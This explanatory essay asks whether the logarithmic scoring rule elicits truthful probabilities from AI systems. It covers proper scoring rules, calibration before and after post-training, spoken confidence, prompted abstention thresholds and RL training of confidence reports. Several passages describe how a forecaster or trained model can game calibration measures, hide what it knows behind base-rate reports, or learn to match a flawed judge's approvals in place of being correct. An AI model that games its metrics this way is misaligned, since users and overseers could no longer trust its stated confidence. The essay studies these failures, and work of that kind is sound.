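# Is the logarithmic score a truthful way to elicit probabilities from AI systems?

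## What the logarithmic score guarantees, and for whom

The logarithmic score is a rule for grading probability forecasts. A forecaster states a probability for each possible outcome and, once the result is known, receives the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. This is one of several scoring rules that meteorologists, economists and psychologists have used to compare and pay forecasters since the middle of the twentieth century. Its appeal rests on a short proof that a forecaster who wants the highest expected score can do no better than report exactly what it believes.

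Developers now apply the same rule to AI systems. A large language model, a program that learns to write text by predicting it piece by piece, can answer a question and then state how likely its answer is to be right. People who rely on the answer want that probability to be honest, and training the model on a score that rewards honesty seems like the obvious way to achieve this. Whether the theorem applies to a trained model as it does to a human forecaster depends on what it proves and what it assumes.

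### The proof, and the price of a lie

When there are two outcomes, a forecaster reports a probability q that an event will happen. The score is ln q, the natural logarithm of q, if the event happens, and ln(1 − q) if it does not. A report of 0.8, for example, earns −0.22 if the event happens and −1.61 if it does not. Logarithms of probabilities are never positive, so the best possible score is 0, which a forecaster earns only by giving probability 1 to what happened. With more outcomes, the forecaster reports probabilities q₁, q₂, …, qₙ that add up to 1 and receives ln qᵢ when outcome i occurs. Machine-learning engineers usually flip the sign and minimize the result, which they call log loss or cross-entropy.

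Suppose the forecaster's own probabilities are p₁, …, pₙ. Under these probabilities, the report q has an expected score of Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ. By Gibbs' inequality, this sum is greatest when, and only when, q equals p.

The proof needs one fact about logarithms: ln x ≤ x − 1 for every positive x, with equality only at x = 1. (The straight line x − 1 touches the logarithm's curve at that point and runs above it everywhere else.) Put x = qᵢ/pᵢ, multiply both sides by pᵢ, and add up over the outcomes to which the forecaster gives some probability:

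Σ pᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ) ≤ Σ pᵢ(qᵢ/pᵢ − 1) = Σ qᵢ − Σ pᵢ ≤ 1 − 1 = 0

The left-hand side is the expected score of the report q minus the expected score of the honest report p. So no report beats honesty. A tie requires every ratio qᵢ/pᵢ to be 1, and then the report is the honest one. (Outcomes with pᵢ = 0 make no trouble, since once q matches p elsewhere there is no probability left over to put on them.)

A scoring rule is strictly proper when forecasters maximize their expected score only by reporting their own probability. The Book of Statistical Proofs' *Log probability is strictly proper scoring rule* uses calculus to prove that the logarithmic score has this property for two outcomes. If a forecaster believes the probability is p and reports q, the slope of the expected score is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q). The slope is zero only at q = p, and the curve bends downward throughout, so the expected score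 is highest there.

The inequality also prices each lie. Honesty beats the report q by

Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ − Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ),

which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, information theory's standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise.

A forecaster who believes an event has probability 0.7 and reports 0.7 has an expected score of 0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3 = −0.611. Exaggerating to 0.9 lowers the expected score by 0.154, to 0.7 × ln 0.9 + 0.3 × ln 0.1 = −0.765. The exaggerated report scores better when the event happens, which the forecaster expects seven times in ten (−0.105 against −0.357). It still scores worse on average, because it does much worse the other three times (−2.303 against −1.204). A report of 0.5, which understates the forecaster's confidence, also lowers the expected score, by 0.082.

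Many sensible-looking payment rules lack this property. Frongillo (2013), in *Eliciting Private Information from Selfish Agents*, tells a story about a supervisor of weather stations who pays each stationmaster $50 times the probability they reported for what actually happened. A stationmaster who thinks rain is 20% likely expects $34 for reporting 20% and $40 for reporting 0%. Soon nearly every station forecasts 0% or 100%. The supervisor fixes this by charging for squared error instead.

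### The Brier score, and what is peculiar to the logarithm

That squared error is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. A forecaster who reports q scores (q − x)², where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and lower is better. With belief p, the forecaster expects a score of (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is again lowest when q = p. Misreporting raises the expected score by the square of the difference between report and belief, so reporting 0.9 with a belief of 0.7 adds 0.04.

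The Brier score is therefore strictly proper too, as are infinitely many other rules. For each of these rules, an honest forecaster's expected score is a strictly convex function of its belief p. For the log score, this function is p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), a U-shaped curve that reaches 0 at both ends and −0.693 in the middle. If the report is held fixed while the belief varies, the expected score is a straight line. That line touches the curve where the belief equals the report and lies below it everywhere else, and the gap is the expected score the forecaster loses by misreporting. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) prove in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that every reasonable strictly proper rule arises from a strictly convex curve, and that every such curve yields a strictly proper rule.

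Later writers trace the logarithmic score to Good's *Rational Decisions* (1952), which suggested a method for encouraging people to make accurate probability estimates and noted its link with information theory. In *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures* (1966), Shuford, Albert and Massengill wanted to grade students on how sure they were of their answers. Leonard Savage made proper scoring part of the foundations of subjective probability in 1971. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), John McCarthy had already characterised the proper rules for finitely many outcomes in 1956, and Gneiting and Raftery completed the general theory in their 2007 paper.

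With so many proper rules on offer, honesty alone is no argument for the logarithm. It has two features of its own.

The logarithmic score is local, meaning that it depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. McCutcheon's *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* gives a short proof that no other proper rule is local when there are three or more outcomes. Suppose the score is a smooth function f of the probability given to the actual outcome. If honesty is optimal, then moving a tiny amount of probability from outcome 1 to outcome 2 in the honest report must gain nothing, which requires p₁f′(p₁) = p₂f′(p₂). This must hold for every pair of probabilities, so x f′(x) is constant, and f is a multiple of the logarithm plus a constant.

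Locality is a large part of why language models train on log loss. As Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length. Nobody can therefore compute a whole-text score that depends on the probability of every possible text, but the log score depends only on the probability of the text that appeared. Locality doesn't help in choosing a rule for scoring a model's confidence in its own answer, because the only outcomes are "right" and "wrong". The probability of one determines the probability of the other, so the Brier score is just as local.

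The log score's unlimited penalty is the feature that matters with two outcomes. A forecaster who gives probability 0 to what happens gets a log score of minus infinity, whereas the worst possible Brier score is 1. The two rules also treat small nonzero probabilities very differently. If an event has probability 1% and the forecaster reports 0.1%, the expected penalty for misreporting is 0.014 under the log score and 0.00008 under the Brier score.

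Critics have long objected to the infinite penalty. McCutcheon quotes Shuford and colleagues asking "how can one give a student a score of minus infinity?", and quotes the economist Reinhard Selten, who objected in 1998 that the rule treats a wrongly reported zero as unforgivable. McCutcheon replies that the penalty grows slowly as the reported probability shrinks. If an outcome occurs after the forecaster gave it one chance in a trillion, the penalty is about 40 bits, or 28 on the natural-log scale used here. Only an exact zero brings an infinite penalty, and someone who means an exact zero would accept any bet against the event.

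Engineers tend to avoid the infinite penalty by putting a floor under the score, but the theorem then no longer holds. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains language-model agents to forecast events, gives the counterexample for a floor of 0.001, where any reported probability below 0.001 scores as if it were 0.001. If a forecaster's belief lies below the floor, reporting 0 scores the same as an honest report on the unlikely outcome and slightly better on the likely one. The problem extends somewhat above the floor: at a belief of 0.002, an honest report has an expected score of −0.0144, while reporting 0 has −0.0138. Honest reporting scores better only from about 0.0027 upwards. The range below that is negligible for most questions, but for rare catastrophes it covers all the probabilities of interest.

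### One theorem, two readings

Gibbs' inequality relates two probability distributions, p and q, whatever they represent. P and q mean different things in two of its uses, and people discussing "honest" AI easily confuse the two uses.

In the elicitation reading, p is a belief that somebody already holds, q is what they report, and the score is their reward. Shuford and colleagues had this reading in mind. A student, at any level of knowledge, maximises the expected score if and only if the report matches their actual degree of belief. The theorem shows that the student has an incentive to report honestly, but not that the belief is accurate. A student who is mistakenly 90% sure of an answer still maximises the expected score, by their own estimate, by writing 90%.

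The estimation reading doesn't require anyone to hold a belief. In this reading, p is a frequency in a data set, q is the output of a formula with adjustable numbers, and a fitting procedure tunes those numbers to make the average log loss small. Suppose one input occurs 1,000 times in the data and the outcome is "yes" in 700 of those cases. The average loss on those 1,000 cases is −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q), which is the expression from the worked example with its sign flipped, and it is smallest at q = 0.7. A system fitted this way comes to output the frequency of the outcome given its input.

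Gneiting and Raftery describe a general method of estimation, which is to choose the parameters that maximise the mean score over a sample. As the sample grows, the chosen parameters should approach the true ones. Maximum likelihood is the case where the score is the logarithm. *The geometry of proper scoring rules* describes the same procedure as picking the member of a family of distributions with the smallest divergence from the data. For a language model, the outcomes are tokens, which are words or word fragments. Shao and colleagues show that the loss reaches its minimum when the model's probability for every next token, given the text so far, equals the probability in the data.

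The estimation result also requires plentiful data, a formula flexible enough to express the right frequencies, and a fitting procedure good enough to find them. These are the frequencies of whatever is recorded in the data, such as how often a certain word follows a certain sentence, which is different from how often the resulting statement is true.

Reinforcement learning (RL) doesn't fit neatly into either reading. In RL the training program samples outputs from the model, a grader (a person, a program or another model) gives each output a number called a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make outputs with high rewards more likely. Often the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence the model stated, and then Gibbs' inequality has no bearing on that confidence. Developers can instead make the log score of the stated confidence part of the reward.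 This resembles marking a student by the log score, except that a student knows about the mark and reasons about it. In RL the algorithm uses the reward to adjust the model, and the model may or may not represent the reward.

In that case, the theorem supports a claim about the result of training. If training finds the reports with the highest average reward, then for any group of situations the model cannot tell apart, it will report how often its answers there were right. The reward scheme is then a way of estimating that frequency. Calling the report honest requires the further assumption that the model holds some internal probability and that the report expresses it. A report could match the record of right and wrong answers even if that assumption were false.

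### Truthful, calibrated and informative

Reports can be truthful, calibrated or informative, and none of these properties implies the others. A report is truthful if it matches what the forecaster believes. A set of reports is calibrated if the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that, for example, 70% of the answers given 70% confidence are right. Reports are informative if they differ between the cases that turn out well and those that turn out badly.

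Researchers mostly measure calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They group answers by similar stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size. A perfect ECE is 0. A common measure of informativeness is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer was given more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. AUROC depends only on how the answers rank by confidence, so halving every stated confidence leaves it unchanged.

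Four imaginary forecasters, each judging the same large set of answers, show how these can differ. Half the answers are to easy questions, and 90% of those are right. The other half are to hard questions, and 50% of those are right. The base rate, the share of right answers overall, is 70%.

| Forecaster | Report on easy / hard | Truthful? | ECE | AUROC | Mean log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
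| Tells easy from hard and says so | 0.9 / 0.5 | yes | 0 | 0.74 | −0.509 |
| Tells easy from hard but always reports the base rate | 0.7 / 0.7 | no | 0 | 0.50 | −0.611 |
| Cannot tell easy from hard | 0.7 / 0.7 | yes | 0 | 0.50 | −0.611 |
| Tells easy from hard, sincerely overconfident | 0.99 / 0.8 | yes | 0.195 | 0.74 | −0.693 |

The forecaster that hides its knowledge by always reporting the base rate is perfectly calibrated. Climatological forecasts in meteorology, which repeat the historical average for the date, are a similar case. Gneiting and Raftery note that they are calibrated by construction but often lack sharpness. The sincerely overconfident forecaster is completely honest, yet it scores about as well as if it had answered 50% to every question.

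The two rows with identical numbers show a problem for anybody who wants to check an AI system. One forecaster conceals what it knows and the other knows nothing more than it reports, but no statistic computed from reports and outcomes can separate them. The log score gives forecasters an incentive to tell the truth before they report. The concealing forecaster scores an average of 0.102 lower per question than it would if it reported its beliefs, which is the average divergence between its beliefs and its reports.

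ECE provides no such incentive, which matters because developers may be tempted to train on the measure they intend to publish. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024) examined whether calibration measures reward a forecaster who knows the true probabilities for reporting them. The usual measures do not. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, give an example in which the true probabilities are scattered between 1/3 and 2/3. A forecaster who says 0.5 every time has an ECE that shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. A forecaster who reports each true probability exactly never repeats a number, so every group contains a single answer, the observed frequency in each group is 0 or 1, and the ECE is at least 1/3. Putting nearby reports into one bin reduces this effect but does not remove the problem. Hartline and colleagues prove that replacing all of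 a forecaster's reports with their average never increases the error on the standard measures, whatever the outcomes.

Forecasters who see each result before making their next report can game ECE more cleverly. Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*, describe a series of fair coin flips followed by events that are certain not to happen and then events that are certain to happen. An honest forecaster reports 0.5 only during the flips and ends with a small ECE, because real flips rarely split evenly. A strategic forecaster keeps reporting 0.5 for a few of the certain events, until exactly half of the events given 0.5 have happened and the ECE is zero. The log score would add a penalty of 0.693 each time the forecaster reported 0.5 for an event whose outcome they already knew.

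Hartline and colleagues constructed a calibration measure that makes truthful reporting optimal when the forecaster makes every report before seeing any outcome. Gokul and colleagues prove that, for forecasts made in sequence, no measure can be exactly truthful and still reliably distinguish calibrated forecasters from miscalibrated ones, though a measure can come extremely close. The common versions of expected calibration error (ECE) are fine for describing a forecaster who has no stake in the result, but they are a poor basis for rewarding one.

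### What the proof takes for granted

The proof held p fixed, varied q, and compared averages of ln q. Fitting a model to stored data meets these conditions almost automatically, because the outcomes existed before the model produced any probabilities and only the loss is used to adjust the model. When a model's output helps determine the outcome or the reward, each of the following assumptions needs to be checked separately.

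1. The forecaster cannot choose the event. Gibbs' inequality compares different reports about the same event. Across events, an honest forecaster's expected score is the U-shaped curve described earlier, with its low point at 0.5 and its peaks at both ends. A forecaster free to choose would pick an event it was sure of, and a surely false one pays as well as a surely true one. Shuford and colleagues already treated tests in which the student supplies the answer as a separate case, with a modified score. A language model that writes an answer and then states its confidence in it is in the position of that student.

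2. The report does not influence the event. If saying q changes p, then the p in Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ moves as q moves, and the maximum can land somewhere other than an honest report. A published forecast of a bank run is the textbook case, and an AI forecast that people act on could work the same way.

3. The score is the only reward. In the worked example, raising 0.7 to 0.9 costs 0.154, so any bonus above 0.154 for reports of at least 0.9 makes the lie worth telling. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, analyse an agent whose report earns both a proper score and approval for the decision it triggers. Approval rules that do not follow a straight line in the report defeat truth-telling, and they prove that whenever perfect screening is possible the approval rule that is best for welfare is never a straight line. Confidence reports that decide whether a system may act put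 it in that situation.

4. The forecaster maximises the expected value of the score itself. Doubling every score, or adding 10 to each, changes nothing. Bending the scale does. The exponential of the log score is simply the probability given to what happened, so a forecaster who maximises the average of that exponential is back with the $50 stationmasters and reports 0 or 1. Bend the scale the other way, so that bad scores hurt more than good ones help, and reports drift towards the middle: a forecaster who minimises the average of e^(−score) and believes 0.7 will report 0.60. Economists state the condition as risk neutrality, as in *07 Beliefs*, a set of lecture slides on the subject. Training algorithms that rescale rewards before using them can violate it with no attitude to risk involved.

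5. There is one report and one payment. Adding up scores over many questions is harmless as long as each report affects only its own score. But if an early report changes what a later one can earn, or if only the best score in a field wins anything, the forecaster is maximising some other quantity. In a winner-takes-all contest with many entrants, a report of 0.7 almost never comes first, because somebody bolder beats it whenever the event happens.

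6. Whoever records the outcome gets it right. Suppose a grader accepts every right answer and also, by mistake, one wrong answer in five. A forecaster who believes its answer has a 0.7 chance of being right then does best to report 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76. Gibbs' inequality still holds exactly, but for the event that the grader accepts the answer, and if the grader's errors favour answers that merely look right, a well-trained confidence report will count looking right as being right.

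## Pretrained models and confidence given on request

Pretraining, the first and longest stage in making a language model, meets the conditions of Gibbs' inequality better than any other stage. Developers fit the model to a huge amount of existing text by minimising log loss. A base model, which has had no further training, should therefore have probabilities about as truthful as minimising log loss can make them. But these are probabilities that a text will continue in a particular way, not that an answer is true.

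### What pretraining scores

A language model builds the probability of a text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, so the log score of the whole text is a sum:

ln q(text) = ln q(token 1) + ln q(token 2 | token 1) + ln q(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) + …

Each term is the log score of a separate forecast, and Gibbs' inequality applies to each one. Other strictly proper rules, applied token by token, have the same optimum, although training doesn't reach it equally well with every rule. Shao and colleagues trained translation and summarisation models from scratch on the log, Brier and spherical scores, which are all strictly proper. Training on the log score converged fastest and gave the best results on all three data sets they compared.

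Each of these forecasts gives the probability that a particular token comes next. Suppose a base model receives a quiz question with four options, followed by the word "Answer". It gives B a probability of 0.62, C 0.21, A 0.09 and D 0.08. If the training text contained many quizzes with their answer keys, the next letter is nearly always the right answer, so a forecast of the next letter is also a forecast of which answer is right. If this works perfectly, answers with a token probability of 0.62 are right 62% of the time.

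Suppose the text continues after the answer B, with someone asking how sure the writer is and a reply that begins "I am". For the next token, the model gives "90" a probability of 0.40, "95" 0.30, "80" 0.20 and "60" 0.10, so it most often writes 90%.

Both distributions can be exactly right at the same time. If 40% of the people who write such sentences write "90", then 0.40 is the right probability for that token. But 90% is a poor estimate of the chance that the answer is correct if the true rate is 62%. Its expected log score is then −0.940, compared with −0.664 for saying 62%. Pretraining does not penalize this difference of 0.276, because when "90" is the next token in the data, the loss is −ln 0.40 = 0.916 whether B was right or wrong.

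Even if everybody in the training data were well calibrated, that wouldn't do much to calibrate the model, because their percentages would describe their own chances of being right, not the model's. When a chemist writes 95% under a chemistry answer, training on that text pushes the model toward writing 95% under chemistry answers, however weak its own chemistry is.

### Calibration before and after post-training

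*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) found that the probabilities large pretrained models gave to answer letters were well calibrated when the questions came in a suitable format. The paper also introduced a measure called P(True). The experimenter shows the model an answer it has proposed, asks whether the answer is true or false, and records the probability of the token for "true". This turns a question about truth into a multiple-choice question with a single-token answer.

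A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) included two calibration plots for questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. The pretrained model's curve lay almost on the diagonal, with an ECE of 0.007. After post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, the ECE rose to 0.074.

The same shift appears in recent open models. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, compared successive stages of four openly published training recipes for models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Multiple-choice overconfidence (the average probability of the chosen letter minus accuracy) rose by 0.093 between the stage where models learn to imitate example answers and the stage where they train on preferences between answers, while accuracy hardly changed. A later section covers why preference training makes models more confident.

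Most of this damage is a change of scale. Engineers can sharpen or flatten a distribution by dividing its log-probabilities by a number called the temperature and rescaling the resulting probabilities to add up to 1. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability before rescaling, which turns the 0.62 for B into 0.87 and leaves the order of the letters unchanged. A temperature of 2 then restores 0.62 exactly. Once Moon had fitted a temperature to each stage, the differences in calibration error between stages almost vanished (−0.015 to +0.006). AUROC also hardly differed, so the preference-trained models still separated likely answers from unlikely ones about as well as before. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues similarly found that adjusting a single temperature largely repaired the calibration of a model trained on human feedback.

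### From tokens to meanings

Few real questions have one-letter answers. A model asked for the capital of France might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", and no single token probability gives its confidence in Paris. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) instead sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers mean Paris, the model's confidence in Paris is 70%.

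Nothing in pretraining mentions these groups, so it is surprising that base models turn out to be calibrated on them. The explanation starts from what miscalibration would cost. Suppose that on questions where the largest group holds 70% of the probability, that group is right only 60% of the time. Multiply the probability of every phrasing in the group by the same factor, so that the group's total falls to 60%, and let everything else rise to fill the gap. The relative odds of the phrasings within the group stay as they were, so the log loss changes only through the totals. It falls by

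0.6 × ln(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.3) = 0.023 per question,

which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence again. A model with such a gap therefore has an easy improvement available. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated on meanings exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. They then assume that pretraining finds every improvement that is easy to learn. They have proofs only of weaker versions of that step, and the experiments carry much of the weight.

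The adjustment is easy only if, before settling on a phrasing, the network already contains an estimate of how likely it is to end up saying Paris. A model writes one token at a time, so to make Paris-type answers less likely, it has to shift probability starting with the first token. Such an estimate is plausible for capitals but implausible for a long calculation.

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. Nearly all base models that answered in a word or a sentence were well calibrated, and the small ones were as well calibrated as the large ones. Post-trained models were often poorly calibrated, and usually overconfident. Among models built on one 7-billion-parameter base, the version trained to imitate example answers (still with log loss) stayed fairly well calibrated,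 while the version that also had preference training was poorly calibrated.

Step-by-step reasoning also made base models miscalibrated, but in the opposite direction. On grade-school mathematics, the most common final answer was almost always right but often made up only a modest share of the samples, so the measured confidence was too low. Recent systems commonly reason at length before they answer, and the mechanism that calibrates a base model's short replies gives no reason to expect these systems to be calibrated.

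Even where the mechanism works, it doesn't stop a model from writing falsehoods. If the training text never mentions a person's birthday, a calibrated model can do no better than assign a probability of about 1/365 to each date. The chatbot software then draws one date from that distribution and shows it to the user as a plain statement, which is wrong 364 times in 365. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an open-source model was asked for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, who co-wrote the paper, and told to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

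Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, turned this into a theorem about arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a calibrated base model will get at least roughly 20% of birthdays wrong. The number of facts that appear once is used to estimate how many others never appeared, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The result holds even when the training text contains no errors and many examples of people saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues conclude that a good assistant should be poorly calibrated in this sense, because it should move its probability from the 365 dates to saying "I don't know". So a departure from the base model's distribution isn't always a fault. The multiple-choice overconfidence that Moon measured is harder to justify,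 because it came with no gain in accuracy.

### Asking for a percentage

Most users cannot see token probabilities or practically draw fifty samples per question. They can instead ask the model how sure it is, and the number it writes in reply is called verbalised confidence. Any calibration in this number must come from patterns in the training text or from post-training.

Models have given poorly calibrated confidences when asked for them. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions from dozens of fields, asks models for a confidence along with each answer. Kalai and colleagues report that in mid-2025 most models on its leaderboard had calibration errors above 70%, and none had reached 30% accuracy. Errors that large must come from overconfidence, because an underconfident model could hardly miss by more than its accuracy. The exam's makers chose its questions for being hard,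 so the 70% figure overstates how far off the same models would be on everyday questions.

The smaller open models in Moon's 2026 tests also had trouble with easier material. When told to answer all of 1,000 short factual questions, they got between 35% and 61% right, depending on the model. Their stated confidence was almost always near the maximum. Confidence that barely varies cannot help a user decide which answers to check, even if someone corrects its average level. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings of overconfidence in pretrained models and models trained with RL.

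### Announcing a scoring rule in the prompt

Shuford and colleagues told their students how their answers would be scored, and by the theorem the students then had a reason to be honest. Telling a finished model the same thing affects its reply only if training has already taught it to act on such announcements. The model's parameters stay fixed while it answers, it receives no payment afterwards, and a bad score doesn't change it, so the announcement is only more text in its prompt.

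Researchers have mostly tested this with a simpler rule than the log score. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each question, with a threshold t chosen by the examiner. A right answer scores 1, an abstention such as "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −t/(1 − t). If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is above zero exactly when p > t.

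| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score from answering if p = 0.7 | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.7 | answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 | answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.2 | abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −2.0 | abstain |

Nearly all popular benchmarks use the grading rule in the first row. This rule doesn't penalize wrong answers, so guessing is always a better strategy than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues therefore blame such benchmarks for the persistence of hallucination.

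The threshold rule is closely related to the log score. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a rescaled version in which a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one −t, so that answering is a bet worth p − t. Stating a confidence of c then amounts to accepting the bet at every threshold below c and declining it at every threshold above. Tan and colleagues prove that adding up threshold rules, with any positive weights, gives a proper reward for the stated confidence. Equal weights produce the Brier score (with its sign flipped) plus a point for each right answer. The log score corresponds to the weight 1/(t(1 − t)), which grows without limit near 0 and 1. A forecaster who believes 0.7 and says 0.9 has accepted all the losing bets between those two thresholds, and under the log score's weights they add up to

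∫ (0.7 − t) / (t(1 − t)) dt, from t = 0.7 to t = 0.9, = −0.154,

the price of that same lie in the earlier worked example.

If models followed stated thresholds, an examiner could find a model's confidence by raising the threshold t until the model stopped answering. Announcing the log score, which sets every threshold at once, is unlikely to work better if models don't follow even one.

### Do models obey?

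In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested the rule on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using the 4,326 factual questions in the SimpleQA benchmark. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, with one exception. At a penalty of 1, announcing the rule raised Grok 4's average score from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18, with smaller gains for the other two. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question.

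In other tests, models have followed scoring instructions less closely. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told 11 frontier models that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer, allowed them to abstain and asked them to maximise their expected score. The questions covered grade-school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of the questions wrong. At a penalty of 100, a model that answers everything and gets 10% wrong averages −9.1 points per question, whereas abstaining every time would earn 0.

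Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found that several frontier models, too, almost never abstained, even under extreme penalties. They also criticize the models because their stated confidence did not respond to the penalty. This criticism seems misplaced, since an honest probability of being right should not depend on the penalty for being wrong. The models' failure was in deciding whether to answer. According to Moon, the same study improved the models' scores by applying the threshold to their stated confidence afterwards, so the stated confidence contained some information that the models had not used in their decisions.

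The tests may disagree partly because their prompts differed. The prompt from Kalai and colleagues states the confidence threshold and tells the model to abstain below it. Mohamadi and colleagues stated only the penalty, so the model had to work out that a 100-point penalty means a threshold of 99%. This explanation is a guess, because the questions and models also differed.

A model can also abstain more without following the rule. To tell whether models were following it, Moon varied the threshold and the wording independently, on 500 questions and 12 versions of small open models. The extra line in the second row of this table told the model to "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'."

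| Average abstention rate | No rule stated | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule as Kalai and colleagues word it | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| Same, plus the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

Adding one line of wording changed the abstention rate by about 70 points. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed it by less than 1 point with the line. Without the line, abstention fell by 5.5 points when it should have risen. On up to 40% of the items, one model declined to answer at one threshold but answered at a higher one, which is inconsistent with any fixed belief. The 91% abstention rate alone therefore does not show that the models were cautious.

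These models might have failed because they had no usable estimate of their chances of being correct, so Moon supplied one. The prompt showed the model its own earlier answer, the probability that the answer was correct, and the threshold, then asked whether to answer or abstain. The model only had to compare two numbers. On a scale where 1 means following the rule and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the models averaged 0.037. The average rose to 0.182 when the prompt posed the same comparison without any question or answer. Two somewhat larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31 when shown their own answers. But when they had to decide about those answers unaided, raising the threshold changed their abstention rate by only about 3 points.

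Moon got better results by using questions with known answers to convert each model's P(True) into a probability, then having a short program apply the threshold. At thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, the program answered 46%, 17% and 4% of the questions, and 71%, 82% and 89% of those answers were right. But when Moon fitted the conversion on one set of trivia questions and used it on another set about more obscure subjects, the program scored worse at 0.75 than it would have by abstaining every time.

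Training can make a model respond to a penalty for wrong answers where prompting fails. Mohamadi and colleagues included the penalty in the RL reward, giving 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a fixed penalty for a wrong answer. A small model trained on logic puzzles with a penalty of 1 learned to abstain on about 60% of the hard puzzles and 10% of the easier ones, and its error rate fell from 15% to under 2%. With a penalty of 20, it abstained on every puzzle.

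Training a model to follow a penalty stated in the prompt proved harder. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a single model on varying penalties and named the current one in the prompt. The model responded in the right direction but weakly, and it did less well than the models trained on one penalty each. Moon fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to follow thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, then tested it at 0.3. It should have answered more questions at 0.3 than at 0.5, but it answered fewer (17% against 31%). At 0.75 it answered 1% of the questions, but more than 90% when Moon added a request to keep the reply to a few words.

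## Training confidence reports on answers that are already fixed

Even if a model ignores a scoring rule in its prompt, the rule can still shape the model's behaviour when developers use it as the reward in training. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) used the log score this way to train models to attach a confidence to an answer that was already written. Of the ways to apply RL to confidence, this is the closest to what Gibbs' inequality assumes.

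### From question to reward

The main experiment used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions. Training repeated these steps:

1. The model answers a question.
2. The training program freezes the answer, which from then on is part of the input, like the question.
3. The model writes an integer from 0 (certain that the answer is wrong) to 10 (certain that it is right).
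4. A judge program marks the answer right or wrong.
5. The training program divides the integer by 10, works out the log score, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring confidence tokens more likely. The answer's tokens receive no reward.

The judge scores each answer by its word overlap with an accepted answer. It computes the share of the model's words that occur in the accepted answer and the share of the accepted answer's words that occur in the model's, and passes the answer if the harmonic mean of the two, called F1, is above 0.5. This rule rightly passes "Milton" for "John Milton", but it also passes "King George V" for "King George VI", a wrong answer with the same F1 of 0.67. The model therefore learns how often this judge passes its answers, which can differ from how often they are correct. A later section discusses this problem.

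Freezing the answer in step 2 keeps the model from choosing the event it forecasts. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering a hard question correctly. An honest report then has an expected score of −0.693. An absurd answer with a 1% chance of being right, honestly reported at 1%, has a higher expected score of −0.056. If the reward also trained the answer's tokens, training would favour the absurd answer. With the answer frozen, training compares only different reports about the same answer, as the proof does when it holds p fixed and varies q.

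The meaning of p is less obvious here. A frozen answer is either right or wrong, so its p is 1 or 0. Bani-Harouni and colleagues define p as the likelihood of being right given the model's internal knowledge. In training, this has to mean the frequency of right answers among those the model cannot tell apart. If 70 out of 100 such answers are right, training pushes the model towards reporting a confidence of 7 out of 10.

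Freezing the answers keeps the reward from pushing them in any particular direction, but they can still change. The same network produces both the answer and the confidence, so adjusting it for one can disturb the other.

### What the training achieved

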